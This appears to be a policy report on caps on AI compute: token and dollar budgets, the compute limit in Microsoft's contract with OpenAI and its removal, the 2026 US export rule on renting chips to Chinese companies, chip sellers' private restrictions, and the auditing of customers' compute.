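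Not all large companies behave like OpenAI. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect heavier AI use with more useful features for customers. A company that can't tell what it gains from its tokens may limit them even if they are worth the money. Price and budgets therefore seem to restrain hobbyists and companies that doubt the benefit. They are least likely to restrain an AI developer whose own research depends on the output, the kind of company a cap on frontier AI would target.

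A seller can limit even a rich customer's use by refusing to supply more. When Google ran short of computing capacity in 2026, it restricted Meta's access to its Gemini models. Meta, which had recently used tens of trillions of tokens in a month, then asked its employees to use tokens more efficiently. Google restricted access to protect its own capacity, but a seller could do the same to enforce a compute cap.

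### Why tokens and dollars are loose limits on compute

A hard cap in tokens or dollars would still be an unreliable cap on compute, because the amount of computation behind each token or dollar keeps changing. A token from a model a tenth of the size, for instance, takes about a tenth of the computation. Suppose a customer always uses its full allowance, and one thing changes at a time:

| Change | Compute allowed by a token cap | Compute allowed by a dollar cap |
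|---|---|---|
| The customer moves to a model a tenth of the size, at a tenth of the price | Falls by 90% | Stays the same |
| The seller halves the price of the same model | Stays the same | Doubles |
| The seller switches to a model half the size and keeps the price | Halves | Halves |

Real prices don't follow model size this neatly, because they also include the seller's profit and any discount it offers to win customers. Uber's $1,500 would buy 50 million output tokens at Copilot's price for GPT-5.5 and 1.2 billion at its price for GPT-5.4 nano. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out which purchase involves more computation without knowing how large the two models are.

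Efficiency gains also change how much chip time an allowance covers. ANI reported that OpenAI cut the cost of serving its models by 20% in 2026 with software that one of its own models helped improve. If the saving came entirely from using less chip time, a fixed number of tokens now takes 20% less chip time to process. An allowance in dollars also covers 20% less chip time if OpenAI keeps its prices the same. If OpenAI cuts its prices by 20%, the same dollars buy 25% more tokens and use as much chip time as before.

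The amount of useful work done per token also changes. In October 2026, GitHub released Copilot Fusion, which sends each part of a task to a suitable model. By GitHub's figures, Fusion at its highest setting scored slightly better on a coding test than Claude Code with a leading Anthropic model, at about half the cost and with about half the tokens. A developer who switches to it can do about twice as much on the same budget. This helps if the budget is meant to save money, but it weakens any cap meant to limit what people can do with AI.

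A cap on one model also tends to push compute towards others. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The chips assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

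## The limit on Microsoft's training runs in its contract with OpenAI

From at least March 2024 until October 2025, a contract with OpenAI limited the size of the models Microsoft could train for itself. Microsoft owned the data centres and OpenAI rented them, so the customer was limiting its cloud provider's training. OpenAI also competed with Microsoft, which gave it a reason to want the limit kept.

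### What the contract limited

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually put in $13 billion, in return for the right to use and sell OpenAI's models. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the deal also barred Microsoft from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI) and from training any model above a computing threshold. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI unit, told them, "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation."

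The companies' 2019 contract defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A ban on pursuing such a system is hard to apply, because almost any work on large language models might be a step towards it. With a compute threshold, the parties can at least measure how much compute was used.

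Microsoft could still develop smaller language models and image and voice systems, as Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) noted. The ban on building AGI was due to last until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. It is unclear whether the compute threshold had the same end date.

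The unit is unclear too. Goldman and Kahn write that the contract measured the limit in "FLOPS", which they define as calculations per second, but they also call it a rough approximation of the cumulative computing power used in training. A rate and a total would have had very different effects. If the limit was a total of 10^26 FLOP, then at 40% utilisation 15,000 H100s would reach it in 193 days and 100,000 H100s in 29, and both runs would have to stop there. If the limit was a rate equal to the peak speed of 15,000 H100s, Microsoft could not have used the larger cluster at all, but it could have kept the smaller one running indefinitely, even past 10^26 FLOP.

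A total seems more likely, since the purpose was to limit how large a model Microsoft could train. But that is an inference from a journalist's paraphrase, and the contract may have used some other measure.

### The thresholds of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement that lets Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The agreement kept a compute limit, which OpenAI says applies only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI. OpenAI described the compute thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time. "Systems" could mean clusters of chips, so this description also leaves the thresholds' unit unclear.

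The new limit was much looser than the old one. A model that Microsoft built entirely from its own research could be any size. Even a model that used OpenAI's technology would at first fall well below the limit. If the threshold were ten times the compute of the leading models, and that compute grew fourfold each year, the leading developers would take about 20 months to reach it.

OpenAI had good reason to keep some limit on the use of its technology. Microsoft held rights to the weights of OpenAI's models and to the code for fine-tuning them, so it could continue training a finished OpenAI model, which costs far less than starting from nothing. The announcement doesn't specify whether the compute OpenAI had already used would count toward the total. If OpenAI had used 10^26 FLOP on the original model and Microsoft added 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP if the contract counts OpenAI's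 share and 10^25 if it doesn't.

To apply these thresholds, OpenAI would also have to know where Microsoft's methods came from. That is harder to establish than the number of chips, because an engineer who has read a rival's confidential research can use an idea from it without copying any code. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* describes one of the company's newer models as trained from scratch, without distillation (training on another model's output) from third-party models. If the model used nothing else of OpenAI's, the October thresholds would not have applied to it at any size.

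The thresholds would lapse once OpenAI declared AGI and an independent panel of experts verified the declaration. This makes sense as commercial protection, because OpenAI would by then have reached AGI first, but it would be backwards in a safety cap, since the limit would disappear just as the models became most powerful.

### What happened to them in April 2026

The companies amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's summary doesn't mention compute thresholds or any limit on its own training. According to the summary, OpenAI's revenue payments are now independent of OpenAI's technological progress. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took this as a sign that the companies had dropped the AGI clause, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI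 and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that they had scrapped the clause.

| | Microsoft's own AGI work | Compute limit | End of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 October 2025 | Barred, reportedly until 2030 | On any model Microsoft trained | Not public |
| From 28 October 2025 | Allowed | On models that used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI | Declaration of AGI |
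| From 27 April 2026 | No restriction mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Outsiders cannot tell from these announcements whether the thresholds still apply. The companies may have dropped them along with the AGI clause, since the thresholds were due to end when AGI was declared. Or they may have kept them, with or without a new end date. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, so there is still technology that a threshold could cover.

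The thresholds probably matter less now. The Irish Times quoted OpenAI as saying it was winding down the transfer of its frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products. Microsoft will therefore have less and less of OpenAI's newest research to build on.

### The missing terms

Neither company has announced the size of the original cap or the October thresholds. Nor has either publicly explained how anyone would measure Microsoft's compute, whether OpenAI could audit it, or what Microsoft would owe for going over, and there is no public sign of an overage charge.

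Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026, made some details of the two companies' relationship public. The exhibits included their 36-page contract from 2019, though coverage of it focused on the definition of AGI. The companies have revised their deal several times since 2019, so we can't tell from that contract which terms bound Microsoft in 2025.

Microsoft's own models are a rough clue to the limit. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* that the company trained MAI-1-preview, a text model released in August 2025, on about 15,000 H100s, but he didn't say how long the run took. At 40% utilisation, a month on those chips comes to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and three months to 4.7 × 10^25. If the run took at least a month, the cap was a total, and Microsoft kept to it without a waiver, then the limit was above 1.6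 × 10^25 FLOP. This is only a lower bound, and it depends on several uncertain assumptions.

### Why Microsoft seems to have stayed below the cap

There is no public evidence that Microsoft broke the limit, and OpenAI had strong reason to object if it did. Unlike a cloud company selling extra hours, OpenAI would have earned nothing from a larger training run at Microsoft, and it could have lost business. The Decoder reported that by March 2023 the two companies were already competing for the same corporate customers. If Microsoft had built a strong model itself, it would also have had less need for OpenAI's.

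Microsoft had a lot to lose from a dispute. According to GeekWire, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" when it decided to invest. Products such as Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could have retaliated without going to court, by sharing less. It may already have been sharing selectively. Suleyman reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations, and Microsoft's teams struggled to understand techniques such as "chain of thought", in which a model works through a problem in steps.

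OpenAI also had a fair chance of noticing a breach without a right to audit. Microsoft published how many chips it used to train MAI-1-preview, it hired people from OpenAI, and the two companies' executives met daily. More importantly, a model has to be on sale to take customers from OpenAI, so OpenAI could test it. This is much less reassuring for a cap meant for safety, because a dangerous model can do harm without being sold.

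But Microsoft may have stayed below the cap because it lacked the chips for anything larger. Nadella testified that the company couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing away from its own AI teams. Microsoft used 15,000 chips for MAI-1-preview, while Musk's company xAI used more than 100,000 for Grok. The Information reported that Microsoft had earlier planned to give its MAI-1 model roughly 500 billion parameters, when OpenAI's GPT-4 already had more than a trillion.

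Events after the cap ended support this explanation. In April 2026, five months after announcing a new team to build frontier models, Suleyman said that Microsoft still could not train at the very largest scale, according to the Financial Times' *Microsoft launches ‘mid-class’ AI model as compute limits bite*. He expected to have enough computing power later that year. The company had to divide its data centres between its own research and customers, including OpenAI, and shortages of equipment, power and labour were delaying new ones. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026) gives 2027 as his target for reaching the state of the art. If the cap had been the only obstacle, Microsoft could have started a much larger run soon after October.

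The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because the cap may have caused some of the shortage. A company has little reason to set aside a huge cluster for its own research if a contract forbids it to train the models that would need one. Data centres take years to plan and build, so decisions made under the cap would still have limited Microsoft in 2026.

Microsoft also seems not to have been content to rely on OpenAI. GeekWire described an internal email from April 2022 in which Nadella worried that OpenAI would outgrow Microsoft as Microsoft had once outgrown IBM, which had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers. Gizmodo later quoted Suleyman as saying that Microsoft had been "sort of set free" from the contract. He has an obvious interest in blaming the contract for the weakness of Microsoft's earlier models, but he would also have known what his team wanted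 to train.

The cap probably affected what Microsoft planned and bought, and probably never had to stop a run that was ready to start. This is evidence that a contract can have some effect, but much weaker evidence that one could hold back a developer that already had 100,000 chips and wanted to use them.

Compute may also have mattered less than it seemed. In *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, Ehsan (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had trained a model that beat OpenAI's flagship with a quarter of the computing power. Depending on where the old threshold stood, Microsoft might have been able to train such a model without exceeding it.

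### How the parties bargained it away

The cap ended because each company wanted something else more. In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm, which it hoped to list on the stock market. This gave Microsoft leverage of its own, and it withheld approval while it pressed for changes to the AGI clause and for rights to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030.

In the October agreement, OpenAI got Microsoft's support for the restructuring and more freedom to work with other companies. Microsoft got the right to pursue AGI, a large commitment from OpenAI to buy its cloud services, and access to OpenAI's models through 2032, even after AGI. If the 2030 date was right, the bar on Microsoft's AGI research ended more than four years early.

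The parties to a private cap can always make this kind of bargain. Suppose larger training runs are worth $20 billion to the capped company and would cost its rival $5 billion in lost business. Any payment between those two figures leaves both better off, so they have good reason to lift the cap. The payment needn't be in cash, and in October 2025 it was bundled with a dozen other terms. If the larger runs also did $50 billion of damage to everyone else, the bargain would be just as attractive to the two companies, because the payment only has to cover the rival's losses.

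The companies needed no outsider's consent to remove this cap, and Goldman and Kahn's article about it appeared only after it had ended. Their later changes came quickly. On 27 February 2026, they jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged, but two months later they had removed the AGI clause. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned that this would violate their contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Nadella negotiated the new terms themselves in a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

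## The US limit on compute rented to Chinese companies

Microsoft and OpenAI could lift their cap whenever both agreed. Since 19 November 2026, cloud providers outside the United States and their large Chinese customers have not been able to do the same without the US government's agreement. The government controls the supply of American chips rather than regulating the rental contract directly. A provider that rents too much computing power to Chinese companies needs a licence to receive more chips.

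### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to chips shipped to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. But the 2023 rule did not expressly cover a foreign company that bought the chips itself and rented out their use, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Chinese companies rented chips this way, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

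The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have let 18 allied countries import chips without limit. Most other countries would each have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A single buyer could also have imported 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. Cloud companies with approval to build around the world would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

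The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and nothing replaced it for the next 18 months. In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on chip sales to China. Chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X can now be licensed case by case, with a cap on volume and a requirement to list remote users. BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted the same chips for use outside China, according to the Federal Register (2026). So a Chinese company might get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai, but probably not in its own data centre in Malaysia. It could apparently rent another company's H200s in Malaysia without a licence.

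### What triggers the licence requirement

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added the new limit to the US export regulations as section 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to send covered chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. The covered chips range from Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, to its B300, according to the law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026).

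The test applies to the data centre as a whole, not just to the chips in the shipment. Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer and then orders 5,000 more for European customers. As the section is worded, the new order needs a licence too, because the chips are going to a data centre that is already over the limit. A provider that exceeds the limit therefore subjects all its future chip orders for that site to government review.

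The 12 million TPP limit is the point at which BIS's approval becomes necessary, not an absolute maximum, because BIS can approve any amount. It considers applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions don't apply.

The limit does not apply when a Chinese developer rents chips in a US data centre over the internet, though sanctions or other rules may. Section 744.24 covers exports and later movements or changes of use abroad, and National Law Review points out that a chip in Virginia has not been exported.

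### How to count to 12 million

Computing power counts towards the limit if it comes from one data centre or from several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked when a network connects them and they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. A digital connection is enough. According to AnJie Broad, common ownership alone does not link data centres, so two sites that belong to the same company but run separately have separate limits.

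The rule is less clear about whether the limit applies to each Chinese company separately or to all of them combined. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one data centre. Together they have 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit, but each has only 1.6 million. In one passage of its explanation, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. In others it refers to supplying "companies", which suggests a combined count. Law firms also disagree. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a company, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that all the companies covered by the rule receive. AnJie Broad concludes that the text doesn't settle the question.

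Each reading fits part of the rule's purpose. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, and a developer with 100 chips can't do much of that, however many chips other customers rent. But counting each customer separately would let a provider fill an enormous data centre with Chinese customers renting 700 chips each, which is hard to reconcile with a rule about data centres that supply "significant volumes" of compute. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a careful provider has to count all its Chinese customers' chips together.

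On either reading, the limit doesn't apply to the total a customer rents from unlinked providers. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten separate companies and have 111 million TPP, more than nine times the limit, without any provider exceeding it. The developer couldn't easily use them all for a single training run, because the chips in a large run have to exchange data constantly. If it connected them, the ten sites might count as linked data centres under the rule, but none of the providers would be well placed to notice.

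Operators may also try to stay below the limit by reorganising their networks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

A second test catches smaller data centres. BIS now interprets the 2023 rule as requiring a licence when a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its total computing power. The two tests can give different answers for a data centre with one Chinese customer:

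| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese customer | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No (9.5 million) | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | Yes (31.7 million) | No |
| 10,000 | 700 | No (11.1 million) | No |

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that chips end up with forbidden users. This applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. A local provider in Malaysia therefore needs approval for its first chip, and BIS can ask about its customers then. The gap for unlinked providers is wider in countries such as Norway or Japan.

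### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to National Law Review, so a data centre exceeds the limit once it rents 758 of them to Chinese companies. Renting them just 223 of Nvidia's B300s, or five of its 72-chip B200 racks, would also exceed the limit.

The limit applies to capacity, so the work a customer can do also depends on time. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP is a peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, that gives

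7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

in a year, just under the EU's threshold. A customer that keeps the chips for longer can pass it.

A developer can also get twice as many operations from the same allowance by training at 8 bits instead of 16, if utilisation stays the same. This applies to chips such as the H100, which do twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16 and so have the same TPP at both bit lengths.

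| Size of training run | Time needed at 16 bits | Time needed at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

The limit is therefore an obstacle to the largest training runs, since developers are unlikely to wait five years for a model. It is much less of an obstacle to mid-sized runs, fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning on a model that the developer trained elsewhere. The same chips could also run a model with 100 billion parameters for customers, generating about 47 trillion tokens a year.

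### What suppliers have to know

A supplier breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which under the export regulations includes being aware of a high probability of it. Normally this would give suppliers a reason not to ask, but a supplier that wants to show it didn't know has to obtain details of the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to hand them over. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

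Suppliers have to check whether anyone in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the limit by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the wording seems to require suppliers to look at both ownership and control, and control is harder to determine from a share register.

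Providers also have to consider what their customers do with the chips. The limit covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, and BIS interprets this to include customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company, help to train them, or provide models to it. A Dutch start-up that rents 2,000 H100s to build a model for a Chinese client could push its provider over the limit. The provider's bills would show only a Dutch company and 2,000 chips, so the provider would have to ask about the work or require the customer to declare it.

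Licensing duties continue after delivery. A supplier that ships covered chips without a licence must tell the buyer that using them for Chinese companies above the limit will require one, and that whoever uses them that way must apply for it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Katten adds that the notice must be in writing. If the data centre later changes customers and passes the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within the country, although the chips have not moved. The current operator needs the licence even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. Data centres that American companies operate abroad are not exempt.

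### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that were already over the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. AnJie Broad warns that they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. An operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions". Chips already on their way when BIS published the rule could still arrive under the old terms if the shipment was complete within 30 days.

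The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The supplier has to name the Chinese company, state how much TPP it gets and show that the company uses the chips for nothing else. Systems that generate text, images, video or software don't qualify.

The licence exemption for recommender systems will be hard to check, because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers existing services. The relevant section of the rule exempts recommender systems, but Katten points out that the rule's introduction gives their operators 90 days before they need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

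### The private limits of Nvidia and its resellers

Nvidia had reportedly set its own limit two weeks earlier. On 3 November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to customers from outside China, according to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The requirement applied worldwide but only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff told customers about it orally, and it does not seem to appear in any official document, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

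CNBC later described the same policy as refusing to sell to anyone who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. This closely matches BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. Nvidia may have known about that reading in advance, or its lawyers may have read the rule the same way.

A limit on the Chinese share of a provider's business still lets big providers rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times as many as section 744.24 allows at one site without a licence. If it added non-Chinese customers, it could rent even more to Chinese ones. A limit like this may keep a provider from becoming a front for Chinese companies, but it doesn't cap how much computing power they get.

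After the government announced its rule, the companies that sell Nvidia's chips went much further. They warned neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) that they would get no more chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies, according to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, which draws on CNBC's account. The evidence comes from two anonymous sources. Neither Nvidia nor BIS immediately answered CNBC's questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity*. But CNBC also heard that sellers seemed to be looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese customers, which suggests that the sellers were acting on their warning.

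The sellers have understandable reasons to be stricter than the law. To rely on the 12 million TPP limit, a seller would have to know how much each Chinese customer rents, whether the provider's sites are linked and which customers have Chinese owners. It would also have to check all this again before every shipment. With a limit of zero, it only has to ask whether the provider has any Chinese customers. A seller with other buyers waiting also loses very little by refusing a sale.

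### Why losing supply differs from paying an overage charge

Suppose a neocloud can rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer for $5 per GPU-hour, when other customers pay $3. Over a year, the higher price would bring in an extra $35 million. An overage charge of $1 per GPU-hour would come to $17.5 million, so the neocloud would still take the deal.

Now suppose that there is no charge, but the neocloud's chip seller would cancel an order for 50,000 chips if it found out about the deal. If each chip would have earned the neocloud a profit of $1 an hour, it would lose $438 million a year. Even if the neocloud thought the seller had only a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the expected loss of $44 million would be more than the deal is worth. The Chinese developer could offer to cover the loss, but if discovery were certain, it would have to pay about $25 an hour on top of the ordinary price.

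A buyer could still, in principle, breach the contract and accept the loss of supply, but that loss is very large and nobody receives it as payment. A chip seller that cancels an order gives up a sale and earns nothing from the breach, unlike a provider that bills for overage. The rule against contractual penalties is also less of a problem, since the seller is only declining to make another sale, not demanding payment for the breach.

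The cost to the provider is also much larger than a government fine. AnJie Broad gives the maximum civil penalty as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If BIS treated the year's rent of $87.6 million as one transaction, the maximum would be about $175 million. Deliberate violations can also lead to prison, which may worry executives more than either figure.

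Cutting off supply has weaknesses that an overage charge doesn't. It can't deter a provider that has all the chips it wants or plans to leave the business. It also gives a provider that has already broken the limit no reason to stop. If a provider would lose its supplier for renting 2,000 chips to a Chinese company, it may as well rent out 5,000, whereas under an hourly charge it would owe more for the extra chips.

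The threat is also more believable when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, because sellers can refuse one customer and sell to the next. In a slump, refusing a customer would mean giving up revenue they needed, and a provider might reasonably doubt that they would do it. The government doesn't depend on chip sales in the same way, and its warning of "future export restrictions" makes the threat more believable.

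### Whether BIS had the power to do this

BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a cloud provider doesn't send its customer any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would put remote access under export control. WilmerHale argues that BIS, in supporting the bill, seemed to assume it needed a new law, and that it is unclear whether the agency has the authority for every part of the rule. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but by early December the Senate had not.

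The government argues that section 744.24 controls chips, not services. Export law has long let BIS restrict a product according to how the buyer will use it, and renting computing power to a Chinese company is one such use. The argument is quite strong for new shipments but weaker for chips that a data centre already owns, because BIS then has to describe a new customer as a transfer.

The rule's legal basis is weakest for data centres that were over the limit before November, because they haven't changed anything. WilmerHale notes that the rule tells these operators to get a licence within 90 days without identifying which prohibition they would otherwise be breaking. In practice, BIS may not need such a prohibition, because it clearly has the power to restrict future exports to these operators, and most will want more chips.

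The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this uncertainty and would also cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. Nvidia has warned its customers that the bill would give the government broader power over cloud services and could expose providers and their customers to legal action.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told The Next Web he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. WilmerHale reads the announcement as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing the rule. The rule's origin doesn't make it invalid, but BIS, which has to enforce it, may not be its strongest supporter.

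### Whether earlier services were already unlawful

BIS also maintains that some of the renting has been illegal since 2023. It says a supplier exported chips "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company bought them, directly or indirectly, or was going to use more than half of the data centre's computing power remotely. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that a Chinese company receives itself. BIS says companies that broke the 2023 rule under this interpretation should report themselves.

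Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and providers can cite the advice of 2009 and 2014. BIS could reply that the advice covered renting out computing power, while the 2023 rule covers shipping chips. Both positions can be right, because a provider that rented out spare time on its machines exported nothing, but a seller that shipped 10,000 chips to a data centre built for one Chinese tenant may well have shipped them "for" that tenant.

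BIS's more recent guidance doesn't clearly favour either side. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences for chips meant for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. BIS also said that genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop using the chips they had (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*).

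BIS's argument is fairly persuasive for a data centre whose only tenant is Chinese, but much weaker for one whose Chinese customer had 55% of the capacity, because the operator had no obvious way to know that the threshold was half. If that operator reports itself, it accepts BIS's reading of the law and admits a violation. If it doesn't and BIS turns out to be right, the penalty may be higher. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before deciding whether to report.

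### The burden on providers

Holland & Knight describes the new duties as a significant burden on chip sellers, cloud companies and data centre operators. Each has to find out who owns its customers, and often its customers' customers, and keep the evidence. Neoclouds have a further problem because their business depends on keeping expensive chips in constant use. Outlook India's *Nvidia Chip Sellers Warn Neoclouds Against Serving Chinese Firms* points out that some may have to replace their Chinese customers while investors are already nervous about the AI boom.

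Counting the compute shouldn't be very difficult, because a provider knows how many chips it has assigned to each account and can easily look up each chip model's TPP. It is more expensive to find out who owns the customer and who it is training models for. Banks face a similar problem with money laundering, and they spend a lot to manage it imperfectly.

Providers will probably use their contracts to pass some of the work on to customers. Katten recommends that a provider require customers to declare how they will use the chips, ban resale and use by companies from the listed countries, and reserve the right to audit customers, suspend service and terminate. It should also keep a running total of TPP for each group of related customers across linked sites. CoreWeave's terms with OpenAI rule out termination for unlawful use. A provider that had given a Chinese company similar terms might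 have to choose between breaking its contract and breaking the export rules, unless the contract let it suspend service when a regulator demanded it.

However, a provider can't contract out of the rule. AnJie Broad says that a clause making the customer responsible for export compliance doesn't replace a licence or cancel the provider's own duties. The clause can only settle who pays if something goes wrong.

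BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences. This gives countries such as Norway and Japan a reason to care what their data centres rent out, even though neither has signed an agreement.

### The likely effect on Chinese developers

Many Chinese companies that develop AI models train them on capacity rented outside China, so the limit could hurt them. 20,000 H100s in one place would be about 26 times the 12 million TPP limit, so a developer can now rent that many only if its provider gets a licence.

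But without one, it can still rent smaller clusters from unlinked providers, use chips inside the United States, try to buy H200s for use in China under the January 2026 rule, or use Chinese chips. AnJie Broad, a Chinese firm, writes that developers already use domestic chips for the first and largest stage of training, and expects foreign restrictions to matter less over time. Beijing has also been pushing for the use of domestic chips, and banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres about a year before the US rule.

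Chinese companies could also turn to smuggled chips, which become more valuable if renting becomes harder. Earlier in 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA.

The chip sellers' private ban may have a larger effect than the rule itself and be less well targeted. A neocloud that fears losing its chip supply will turn away a Chinese start-up that wants eight H100s to fine-tune a small model, even though that is far less compute than the government considers significant. A large Chinese developer is better placed, because its business may justify a licence application and it can afford to build data centres at home.

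The limit's effect on large developers will depend on how many licences BIS grants. If BIS approves most applications, 12 million TPP will be little more than a threshold for reporting Chinese customers, but if it refuses most of them, the limit will be close to a hard cap at each site. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects companies to want to contest several points, including the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

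## Metering and auditing a customer's compute

A cap on total work is harder to check than the US limit on capacity, because counting the chips a customer rents isn't enough. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits" to estimate how much computation each customer has used. The audits build on a method that Heim and colleagues described in 2024 as compute accounting.

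### Estimating the total

The formula for a customer's compute is

FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

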